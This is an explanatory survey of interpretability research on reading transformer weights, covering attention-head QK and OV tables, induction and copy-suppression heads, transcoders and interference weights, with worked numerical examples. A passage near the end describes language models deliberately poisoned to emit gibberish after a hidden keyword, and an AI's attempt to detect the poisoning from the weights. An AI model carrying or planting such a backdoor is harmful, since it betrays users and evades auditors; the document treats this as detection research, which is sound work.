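Consider a language with only three words, whose embeddings are the = (1, 0, 0), cat = (0, 1, 1) and dog = (0, 1, −1). The second number marks nouns and the third tells the two nouns apart. Suppose the only nonzero entry of W_QᵀW_K is a 2 that pairs the first number of the present word with the second number of an earlier word. The score from "the" to "cat" is then 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Suppose also that W_O W_V doubles the third number and discards the rest, and that the unembedding adds the third number to the score of "cat" and subtracts it from the score of "dog". The two tables are:

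| Attention score from the present word (row) to an earlier word (column) | the | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| cat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 0 | 0 |

| Effect of attending to a word (row) on the score of the next word (column) | the | cat | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| dog | 0 | −2 | 2 |

After "the cat the", the three attention scores are 0, 2 and 0, so the head gives "cat" e²/(e² + 2) = 78.7% of its attention. It adds 0.787 × 2 = 1.57 to the score of "cat" and subtracts the same amount from the score of "dog".

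A direct path also runs from the embedding to the unembedding. It skips the head, so it can only use the current word. Elhage and colleagues found that this path mostly stores which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". If the direct path in this example adds 2 to the logits of both nouns after "the", the network predicts "cat" with a probability of 93%. Without the head, "cat" and "dog" would each have a probability of 47%.

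A real vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries and combined them into patterns of the form "earlier token … present token → next token". One pattern is "Israel … K → nes", which begins to spell Knesset, Israel's parliament.

The tables also predict mistakes. A head that raises "mind" after "keep … in" and "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise "bay" after "keep … in", because the OV table does not depend on the present word.

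Entries in different rows of the QK table are not comparable. The softmax responds only to differences within a row, so adding the same number to a whole row does not change its output. An entry of zero may mean only that another head already does what a nonzero entry would do.

### A test for copying

Many heads in these one-layer models raise the score of whatever token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect this without inspecting billions of entries. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M with eigenvalue λ if Mv = λv. In an OV table, a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises the scores of that same combination.

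In the example, the OV table turns "cat minus dog", (0, 1, −1), into (0, 4, −4), so its eigenvalue is 4. The other two eigenvalues are zero. A random matrix would have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, ten had clearly positive eigenvalues, which agreed with what the researchers saw in the tables.

The eigenvalue test for copying can be wrong about individual tokens. Eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which are the effects of each token on its own score, so positive eigenvalues show that a head copies on average. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, −3) and (2, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet its first token lowers its own score by 1.

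Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a reason the test works. Embeddings stand in for simple features of the form "this token is X", and unembeddings for features of the form "say X". A copying head connects each "this token is X" feature to the matching "say X" feature, so the table between them is roughly diagonal. Substituting embeddings and unembeddings for these features is most accurate in small models.

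### How two heads make an induction head

With two layers, heads in the second layer can read what heads in the first layer wrote. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so one component's output matrix multiplied by a later component's input matrix gives the effective connection between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. A first-layer head can affect a second-layer head in three ways:

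- Q-composition changes the query, and so what the later head looks for.
- K-composition changes the keys, and so which earlier positions match.
- V-composition changes what the later head copies. The two heads then behave like one "virtual" head that moves information in two hops.

To measure composition, the researchers multiplied the matrices of two heads, divided the size of the product by the sizes of the two matrices, and subtracted what random matrices would give. In a two-layer model, the main connection was K-composition between one first-layer head and several second-layer heads, which they named induction heads. Take a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again:

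1. At "Sally", the first-layer head looks one position back and writes "the previous token was Aunt" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head looks for a position whose previous token was "Aunt", and finds "Sally".
3. The induction head's OV circuit raises the score of the token it attends to, so the model predicts "Sally".

The second step predicts that the following table should be roughly diagonal, because each token should match a note about itself:

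W_Eᵀ · W_QK(induction head) · W_OV(first-layer head) · W_E

The K-composition term of the QK circuit had strongly positive eigenvalues for all the induction heads, and so did their OV circuits. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads by the size of their K-composition, but a large product could have had negative eigenvalues, so checking the signs was a real test. The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually go together does not help.

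The matching and copying steps therefore follow from the weights. The evidence that the first head attends one position back came from its attention patterns on text. The researchers later found a software bug in their measure of composition. The main connection was still present in the corrected figures, but two of the induction heads also read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

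### A head that prevents repetition

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-documented weight reading of a single head in a trained language model. It studies head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which earlier researchers had noticed because it lowered the score of the right answer on some narrow tasks. Given "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely.

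Both halves of this explanation are visible in tables:

- **OV circuit.** For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts it among the ten whose scores fall most. On web text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.2% of cases.
- **QK circuit.** The row for each token is the vector that the model uses to predict it, and the columns are earlier tokens. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest score in the row belongs to the same token.

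McDougall and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer on every token in isolation and used the output in place of the plain embedding for the columns and the OV table. They did this because the layer re-encodes each token, and the model's loss is slightly lower if the original embedding is deleted after that point.

They then restricted the head to copy suppression and measured how much of its effect remained. They kept only its attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own score. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output, measured against replacing the head's contribution with its average, and 88.1% in the cases where the head mattered most. Similar restrictions preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in late layers, so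 part of the 76.9% is not specific to this head.

The 76.9% also doesn't measure how much the QK table explains, because the test chose the tokens from the model's running predictions. When McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention using only the directions that appear in the QK table, they recovered 25% of the effect. Treating related words such as "drive" and "driver" together, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token, raised this to 61%.

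The head's actual query contains something besides the predicted word, which the researchers could not identify. The weights therefore show clearly what the head suppresses, but only partly when it does so.

### Assigning a function to every head

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, applied the OV table to whole models, including Llama-3.1 70B. They collected token pairs for 20 relations, such as (France, Paris) for country and capital. A head's score for a relation is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the ten tokens the head raises most when it attends to the first (25 for Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary). They counted a head as implementing a relation if it scored at least 15%.

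To compare these scores with behaviour, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether each head promoted "London". In Llama-3.1 8B, when they forced each head to attend only to the word itself, the two scores correlated at 0.71 or more for 16 of the 19 relations they list. With normal attention the correlation usually stayed high, but it fell from 0.67 to 0.36 for "word to last letter".

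They also removed the heads with the highest scores, up to 150 at a time. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia 12B on four of the relations:

| Relation | Intact model | Highest-scoring heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% |
| Year to following year | 92% | 0% | 87% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Copying | 100% | 68% | 100% |

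Accuracy on tasks that used other relations mostly changed little, so the damage was specific to the relation. Removing so many heads at once shows that the group matters for the relation, but it doesn't show that each head does what its table suggests.

For heads with no known function, Elhelo and Geva picked the 30 tokens whose embeddings each head amplifies most, listed the head's top five outputs for each token, and asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern. GPT-4o described one for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. The rate was 60–96% in the middle and upper layers and 20–60% in the early and last ones. In a human study, GPT-4o was right about whether a pattern existed in 80% of cases.

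This 62% is a share of heads, whereas the 76.9% for copy suppression is a share of one head's effect. A head can have a recognizable pattern in its table and still mostly do something else. The method uses only the OV circuit, so it doesn't show when a head will attend to a given token. It does find extra candidates, including 25 heads in GPT-2 Small that resemble known ones and that earlier studies had not reported.

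### When earlier layers change the input

The token tables are based on the assumption that a head's input at each position is a token embedding, or close to one. In a deep model, that input also includes what earlier layers added, which can matter more than the token.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku whose attention no table of tokens would predict. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" earlier in the text. The researchers found that an earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and had written Zambian features at the "a", which the later head then read. When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

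One remedy is to build the table from features instead of tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, used sparse autoencoders to write the vector at each position as a sum of feature directions, each with a strength. The attention score is then a sum over pairs of features:

score(d, s) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ · (fᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K gⱼ) + remainder

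Here fᵢ and gⱼ are the directions of features at the current and earlier positions, and aᵢ and bⱼ are the strengths of those features on the prompt. The part in brackets is fixed across prompts, like an entry in a QK table. The remainder includes a constant and whatever the features don't capture.

The researchers tried this on the Aunt Sally sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Several heads attended to "Sally" partly because of a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" at that position. When they removed this feature from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

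In a less expected case, the model appeared to judge whether the color of a banana is yellow without first working out the banana's color. Some heads attended from the color to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no.

The eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K were mostly positive for the heads that respond to a match and mostly negative for the others. This check is valuable because it uses no features, whereas the rest of the analysis depends on feature directions learned from activations and so is based only partly on the weights. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) takes a related approach and splits the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts.

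### Competition between positions

How much attention a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own score in the QK table. In the three-word example, "the" always gives "cat" a score of 2. After "the cat the", that score gives "cat" 79% of the head's attention. After "the cat the dog the", "dog" also has a score of 2, so each noun gets 42%. The head's effects on the two nouns then cancel exactly, so it contributes nothing to the prediction.

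Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but does not automatically reveal why a head ignored the other positions. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, otherwise to B" by giving A the higher score, and that someone examining one pair of positions at a time would miss the rule. Luger and colleagues do not know how often heads work this way.

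### Behaviour on ordinary text

The tables also don't show how often a pattern comes up. They include entries for pairs of tokens that may never occur together, and a pattern that stands out in a matrix may account for little of what the head does on real text.

One of the heads that Luger and colleagues examined was already known for helping Claude 3.5 Haiku measure the width of a line. On ordinary text, it also connected the pieces of long words and the two tokens of years such as 1776, which is split into "1" and "776". Feature pairs suggested that it did this for every year from 1000 to 1999. Testing each year showed that it attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that the attention patterns had not revealed either.

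The head that attended to the Zambian "a" shows the opposite problem, a clean pattern in the weights that is hard to find in practice. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country when one of them is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. The head's query and key matrices cause this by making a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities (an average cosine similarity of −0.47) while staying neutral towards those of other cities (0.01). Before these matrices act, countries and their own cities point in slightly similar directions. This geometry explains the test sentences well but covers only part of what the head does, because many of the examples on which the head was most active did not fit the pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

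### Is one head the right unit?

The analysis so far treats each head as a separate unit, but the useful unit might be smaller. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) used singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the weight matrices of Gemma-2-2B into simpler pieces. SVD rewrites a matrix as a sum of modes, each with an input pattern that triggers it, an output direction and a strength. Manvi and Tajreen cut each matrix into blocks of columns and took the strongest modes from each block.

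On Wikipedia text, these modes described what the layers wrote better than modes from the whole matrix did. In the attention output matrix of layer 6, a direction from the blocks captured on average 35 percentage points more of the output than a random direction, while a direction from the whole matrix captured 10 points more.

All 182 matrices, seven in each of 26 layers, passed their tests. But the tests were lenient, since the directions had to beat random ones by a margin of at most 0.5 percentage points on the main test, and the software kept the best passing result from several settings. The value matrices failed until Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with a map fitted to activations. The modes also have no labels, so the method finds pieces of a matrix that the model uses but doesn't explain them.

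The useful unit of analysis could also be larger than a head. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model into components and found that those of the query and key matrices typically span several heads. For example, removing one query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attends to them.

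Luger and colleagues wrote a month later that they knew of no confirmed case of a feature spread across heads in a real language model. The two statements are compatible, because Luger and colleagues were looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head. Attending to the previous token is easy to recognize in one head, even when the weights behind it are spread across several.

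## What makes most layers hard to read

People can read an attention head's tables because each row and column corresponds to a token. The first and last layers of any network have a similar advantage, since each of their weights connects to a known input or output. Weights in the middle layers are harder to read because they connect one unlabelled neuron to another.

Language models run into the same difference when they read weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on three games and showed the raw weights to GPT-6 Astra. Astra worked out where things are on the board but mostly missed how the games work. In the Whac-A-Mole network, it found all nine holes but mistook the action that whacks a mole for one the player avoids. Training never adjusts the weights from a square that stays empty, so the first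 layer's weights show where objects appeared. Ahmed found something similar with Claude, which reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle ones. Several of its claims about what the middle layers compute failed when Ahmed checked them.

### Neurons that switch on and off

Layers with no nonlinear steps between them are easy to read because they collapse into one. Ten such layers with 100-by-100 matrices have 100,000 weights, but a single matrix of 10,000 entries describes everything they do together. In general, k such layers of width m reduce from km² numbers to m². Yip and colleagues point out that ReLUs between the layers prevent this reduction, so about km² numbers remain.

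The smallest example has one input x and two ReLU neurons, which read x with weights 1 and −1. The output is the sum of their activations, which equals |x|. The effective weight from x to the output is 1 when x is positive, because only the first neuron is on, and −1 when x is negative, because only the second is on. Multiplying the weight matrices gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, which wrongly suggests that the output doesn't depend on x.

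Each on/off pattern has its own effective matrix, and the number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of neurons. When neurons read two numbers, each one switches between on and off at a line in the plane, and each region between the lines has its own pattern. Three neurons give at most 7 patterns, and 512 give at most 131,329. In GPT-2, the MLP half of each layer has twice as many weights as the attention half, so the problem affects most of the weights in the layers.

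Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, ran into this obstacle when they asked Astra to explain networks that predict the risk of death after a brain haemorrhage. They trained the networks on simulated patients and planted one relationship in the data, for example that risk rises only when two laboratory values are both high. Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks of 353 weights. On networks of 3,457 weights, it recovered the two-value relationship in one attempt out of three. In the failed attempts, it worked out how the network responds to small changes around a typical patient and assumed the same linear response for every patient. Its slopes were correct, but a sum of linear effects cannot represent a risk that rises only when both values are high.

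Nonlinearity alone does not make a network unreadable, though. Astra had also written a network that plays Breakout, with 20,486 weights, only 815 of them nonzero. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to translate it into ordinary code without running it. Both translations chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. By contrast, a trained network of that shape uses nearly all of its weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) likewise finds explanations for many single weights in transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, but not in ordinary ones.

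### Dividing by a length that changes

Most transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it. This step, layer normalization, subtracts the average of the vector's entries and then divides the vector by its length, apart from some learned constants. The length depends on everything that earlier layers added, so it varies with the input.

Suppose an attention head writes 3 units in some direction, and a later neuron reads that direction with a weight of 1 and switches on above 0.5. Normalization divides the vector by its length before the neuron reads it. If the rest of the vector is at right angles to that direction and has length 4, the total length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the neuron receives 3/5 = 0.6 and switches on. If the rest has length 40, the neuron receives about 0.075 and stays off. The weights are the same in both cases, so a reader can tell from them whether the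 head pushes the neuron toward or away from switching on, but not how strongly.

Comparisons within one position of one prompt still work, because everything there is divided by the same number. The last normalization, just before the output, is even less of a problem because it multiplies all the scores by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest. The probabilities do change, though. For example, if the only two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88%, and halving both scores lowers it to 73%.

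The usual remedy is to freeze the scale. The researcher records the length on one prompt, say 5, and treats division by 5 as a constant. If the attention fractions are fixed too, every path that doesn't cross an MLP layer is again a product of fixed matrices. This description holds only for that prompt. It also leaves out any effect a component has by changing the length. If something removes the other parts of the vector in the example, the frozen calculation still gives 0.6 for the neuron, but the real network would give 3/3 = 1.

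*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) studies language models that fill in blanked-out words. For its weight analysis, it converts models trained with normalization into ones that run without it, so the residual stream splits into exact sums for every input. The conclusions apply to the converted models, and carry over to the originals only if the conversion didn't change the mechanism.

### Three features in two dimensions

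Superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions, adds connections to the weights that no mechanism uses. For example, three features in a plane can have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of its input vector with that feature's direction, multiplying their entries pairwise and adding the results. Each direction's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

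If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the result is exactly right. If the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features come through at half strength. A network whose features rarely occur together loses little this way and can represent a third feature. But someone reading the virtual weights sees three connections of 1 and six of −0.5, and would naturally conclude that each feature inhibits the other two.

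Features must overlap when there are more of them than dimensions. For n features of length 1 in d dimensions, the typical overlap (the root mean square) is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), which is 0.5 for three features in a plane and about 0.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the second case in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. Their network compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and tries to recover them, so 100 of its 10,000 virtual weights are real, each linking a feature to its own output, and the rest are interference. When they trained a second copy from a different random start, the real weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. They then trained a network to compute a more complicated function of 128 features in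 16 dimensions. Here the real and interference weights overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them.

Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. The first compares each virtual weight with the weight an ideal, uncompressed network would have. The second counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it does not increase the loss. Both require data as well as weights. This makes it hard to read a mechanism from the weights alone, because one cannot tell from the matrices which entries to ignore.

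In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same thing in a one-layer model trained on text, with 2.9 million weights and no normalization. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a wide substitute made of more readable features, and multiplied out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which gave about 331 million virtual weights.

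In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". On the direct path from input to output, the largest weight from "IN" raises the score of "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training text. That weight can only make predictions worse, and other paths usually outweigh it. In another case, the largest positive weights into a feature for line breaks in computer code came from positions in the text. A reader would conclude that the feature depends on a token's position, but a second path through attention almost exactly cancels those inputs. Large weights are not always misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights connected it to pieces of Chinese characters.

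Turner and colleagues then used about 537 million tokens to estimate how much each virtual weight changes the output, and removed those with the least effect. Removing 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, compared with a training loss of about 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats but still left about 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the number of weights in the original network. Performance suffered badly when they kept only about as many virtual weights as the original network has weights. The researchers suspect that the solution is a better set of features rather than a better way to choose which virtual weights to remove.

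### The size of the tables

A table of feature pairs has a row and a column for every feature, so ten million features make 100 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues write that Anthropic trains substitutes with tens of millions of features and may eventually need billions.

Token tables are smaller, with 50,257² (about 2.5 billion) entries each in GPT-2. The smallest GPT-2 model has 124 million weights, but its 144 heads have two tables each, for a total of roughly 730 billion entries. The tables contain no information that isn't already in the weights. Each head works in only 64 dimensions, so about 6.4 million numbers determine each table. Multiplying them out makes the table nearly 400 times larger, but each row and column then corresponds to a token.

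The number of paths grows even faster across several layers. At each layer, information can pass through one of the heads or skip the layer, so two layers of two heads give 3² = 9 paths. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, which give 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, not counting those through the MLP layers. Most paths presumably carry very little, but how much each one carries depends on the attention fractions, which vary with the text.

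### The largest models anyone has read

Researchers have nevertheless analysed weights in some fairly large models. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, computed eigenvalues for the query and key matrices of all 9,512 heads in fourteen models. In every head, the symmetric part of the combined matrix (its average with its own transpose) had as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. O'Desky proves that the way heads are built guarantees this for almost any choice of weights. An earlier analysis had suggested that one GPT-2 head suppresses words because of its negative eigenvalues, but the other heads have them too, so their presence alone does not set that head apart.

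The table lists the largest model for each kind of reading as of late 2026.

| What researchers read | Largest model | Weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV tables of all heads (Elhelo and Geva) | Llama-3.1 70B | 70 billion | Which heads carry out 20 given relations |
| Query and key matrices of all heads (O'Desky) | Mistral-Small-24B | 24 billion | Statistics, no mechanisms |
| All weights, as plain text (Goworek and colleagues) | A small language model | 190 million | Which of two models someone had poisoned |
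| All weights, split into parts (Bushnaq and colleagues) | A four-layer language model | 67 million | Labelled parts and some circuits |
| All weights, with a calculator (Liu and Yang) | A patient-risk network | 38,401 | The planted relationship |

In the largest models, researchers have read only the attention heads. They have read MLP layers only in models with 190 million weights or fewer, and with partial success. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tried the splitting method of Bushnaq and colleagues on bigger models and reports poor results on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. The method's interpretability score fell from 0.37 on GPT-2 to 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B.

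The largest openly released models have about a trillion weights, about 14 times as many as Llama-3.1 70B and 15,000 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their main models. Anthropic's researchers have analysed the weights of individual heads in one commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but mostly using features learned from activations.

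### When an approximation is enough

One reply is that an explanation may leave things out, provided somebody measures how much. Yip and colleagues describe the MLP layer of their addition network as an integral, an approximation that is off by 3–5%. This is convincing even though it doesn't account for every ReLU. It helps that their network has only 3,481 possible inputs, so the measurement covers all of them and can't miss a bad case.

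With a language model, researchers can only measure the error on a sample of text, and they usually report an average. An average error of 0.01 nats could come from 0.01 on every token, or from zero on 999 tokens and 10 nats on the thousandth, where the probability of the right token would fall by a factor of about 22,000. The difference hardly matters for predicting typical behaviour, but it matters a great deal to someone checking for rare failures. The poisoned models that Goworek and colleagues trained write gibberish after one particular keyword, so an explanation of a clean model would fit them almost perfectly on ordinary text. Astra picked out the model poisoned throughout training in all ten attempts, because a few rare tokens had embeddings that looked trained, but it never found the keyword.

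Olah and colleagues think people concerned with AI alignment can probably ignore interference weights, since they are noise that training did not favour, but they add that this claim needs serious scrutiny. The network does use these weights when it runs, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

If a formula's error is small on every relevant input, that is evidence only of what function the network computes, not how its weights compute it. When Liu and Yang gave Astra a calculator, it recovered the planted relationship in all 39 attempts, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. In 12 of those attempts, it could query the network's predictions but could not see its weights, and its formulas fitted just as well.

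## Transcoders, bilinear layers and sparse weights

Some researchers avoid the problems of on/off neurons and overlapping features by training a clearer substitute for part of an existing network, or by training a new network whose connections are easy to follow from the start. They can then read the connections without running an input, but those connections are not the ones in the network they originally wanted to explain.

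### A substitute for an MLP layer

A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP layer and learns to produce the same output. It is itself an MLP layer, but a much wider one, and training pushes most of its units to stay at zero on any given input. For an input vector x, it computes

z = max(0, W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Row i of W_enc is that feature's encoder vector, which sets how strongly x activates it. Column i of W_dec is its decoder vector, which the transcoder adds to the output in proportion to the activation. Training minimizes

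‖MLP(x) − output‖² + λ · (sum of the activations)

The first term penalizes any difference from the real layer, the second penalizes activity, and λ sets the balance between them.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders for three language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each GPT-2 Small transcoder has 24,576 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in the model's residual stream (768). In a transcoder for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, about 44 features were active on an average token. The researchers took 50 random features from this transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder and, without knowing which were which, looked for patterns in the text that activated each one. They found a clear pattern for 41 of the transcoder's features and 38 of the autoencoder's.

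The two tools differ more when it comes to connections. A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point in the network, so the route from a feature before an MLP layer to a feature after it still runs through thousands of neurons that switch on and off. A transcoder has a nonlinear step too, but it sits inside each feature. Between the output of one transcoder and the input of a later one, the direct path only involves adding vectors to the residual stream. The direct contribution of feature i to the total of a later feature j is therefore

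(activation of i) × (decoder vector of i · encoder vector of j)

Only the activation depends on the input. The dot product is a fixed connection between the two features.

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions. A "surname" feature in an early layer has the decoder vector (0.6, 0.8), and a "citation" feature in a later layer has the encoder vector (1, 0.5). Their connection is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so a surname activation of 3 always adds 3 to the citation feature's total. A feature with the decoder vector (0.5, −1) has a connection of zero to the citation feature and never contributes to it directly, however active it is. (This ignores layer normalization, which Dunefsky and colleagues treat as multiplication by a constant that they estimate from data.)

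The same calculation works for tokens and attention heads. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with each token embedding shows which tokens activate the feature directly. For one first-layer feature in GPT-2 Small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests it responds to surnames, mostly Polish ones. If the signal travels through an attention head, the head's OV matrix multiplies the decoder vector before the dot product, and the head's attention fraction scales the result.

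### Guessing features without reading the text

To test how well this works, Dunefsky and colleagues tried to determine what features respond to before looking at any text that activates them. They picked nine features at random from the ninth of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers. For each feature, they could examine weights and see which earlier features were active at which positions of a prompt, but they could not see the prompt's words.

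One of these features was strongly active at position 37 of a certain prompt. They traced its inputs and found first-layer features at the same position whose top tokens were all variants of the semicolon. At position 36 they found a feature for years such as 1973, at 35 one that connects to surname features, and at 31 one for an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the text turned out to contain "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

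Five of the nine guesses were right, two were mostly right and two were wrong. One correct guess was that a feature is largely uninterpretable but sometimes responds to Cyrillic text. In one failure, they predicted that a feature would respond to biology as a field of study, but it responded to scientific subjects in general. For seven of the nine features, they also did not let themselves check which first-layer features were active, since those often reveal the word.

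That is a good score for guessing without text, although nine features from one layer is a small sample. The labels came from the weights, but activations on particular prompts helped decide which connections to follow. A second experiment relied more on the weights. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small gives higher scores to years after 37. In a late layer, the researchers found the features whose activations varied most across 100 such prompts, then traced those features' strongest fixed connections back through one attention head to the first layer. The first-layer features they reached had two-digit numbers among their top tokens, although only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are such numbers.

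### Connections across a whole model

Ordinary transcoders give each MLP layer its own set of features. When similar features pass a signal from layer to layer, they form a long chain in which little happens at each step. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The team trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

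The fixed connection between a feature s and a later feature t adds up everything that s writes before t reads:

V(s, t) = (sum of the decoder vectors of s for the layers before t) · (encoder vector of t)

These virtual weights suffer from interference. One feature in the 18-layer model promotes the names of games, but many of its largest connections lead to features with no clear relation to games. Since such connections can join features that never occur together, the researchers multiply every virtual weight by a factor measured on text:

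corrected weight = V(s, t) × E[aₛ aₜ] / E[aₜ]

aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the two features, and E is the average over many tokens. The factor is the average activation of s, with each token counted in proportion to the activation of t. The table applies the factor to four invented connections into the same target.

| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average activation when the target is active | Corrected weight |
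|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the target | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Unrelated, never active at the same time | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Active almost everywhere | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |
| Reliably switches the target off | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The correction removes the unrelated feature, as intended. But it also ranks a tiny weight first because its source is so active, and it removes the most important inhibitor, which is never active alongside the target because it always prevents the target from activating. Ameisen and colleagues report both problems in their own results. The formula also leaves out everything that travels through attention heads, because it covers only the direct path between two features.

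*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* replaces this correction with its measure of each weight's effect on the output. On this measure, the misleading connection from "IN" to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the token's most effective connections. For some features, though, harmful connections still rank near the top alongside helpful ones. The researchers found the old and new measures quite similar, and expect a better set of features to help more than a better formula.

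Restricting the analysis to a narrower task can make the correction unnecessary. Ameisen and colleagues ran 10,000 addition prompts, one for every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model this left 2,931 features, and most of the raw connections between them made sense. For example, features for sums that end in 5 receive input from a feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" and from one for "7 and 8".

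These intermediate features are mathematically necessary. Before the nonlinear step, a feature's total is a weighted sum of its inputs, so it is one term that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second. The totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same amount as the totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so a feature that reads the two numbers directly cannot detect "the sum is 5".

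### Concepts in image models

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained cross-layer transcoders on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. To correct for interference, they multiply each virtual weight by how often the two features it connects are active together.

To test the resulting connections, they chose 50 object classes at random. For each class, they took the ten earlier features with the strongest connections in its circuit, froze them at their average values, and measured how often the model still classified images correctly. They repeated this with features chosen in other ways.

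| Features frozen | CLIP | DINO | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Ten by virtual weight alone | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Ten by joint activity alone | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Ten by both combined | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

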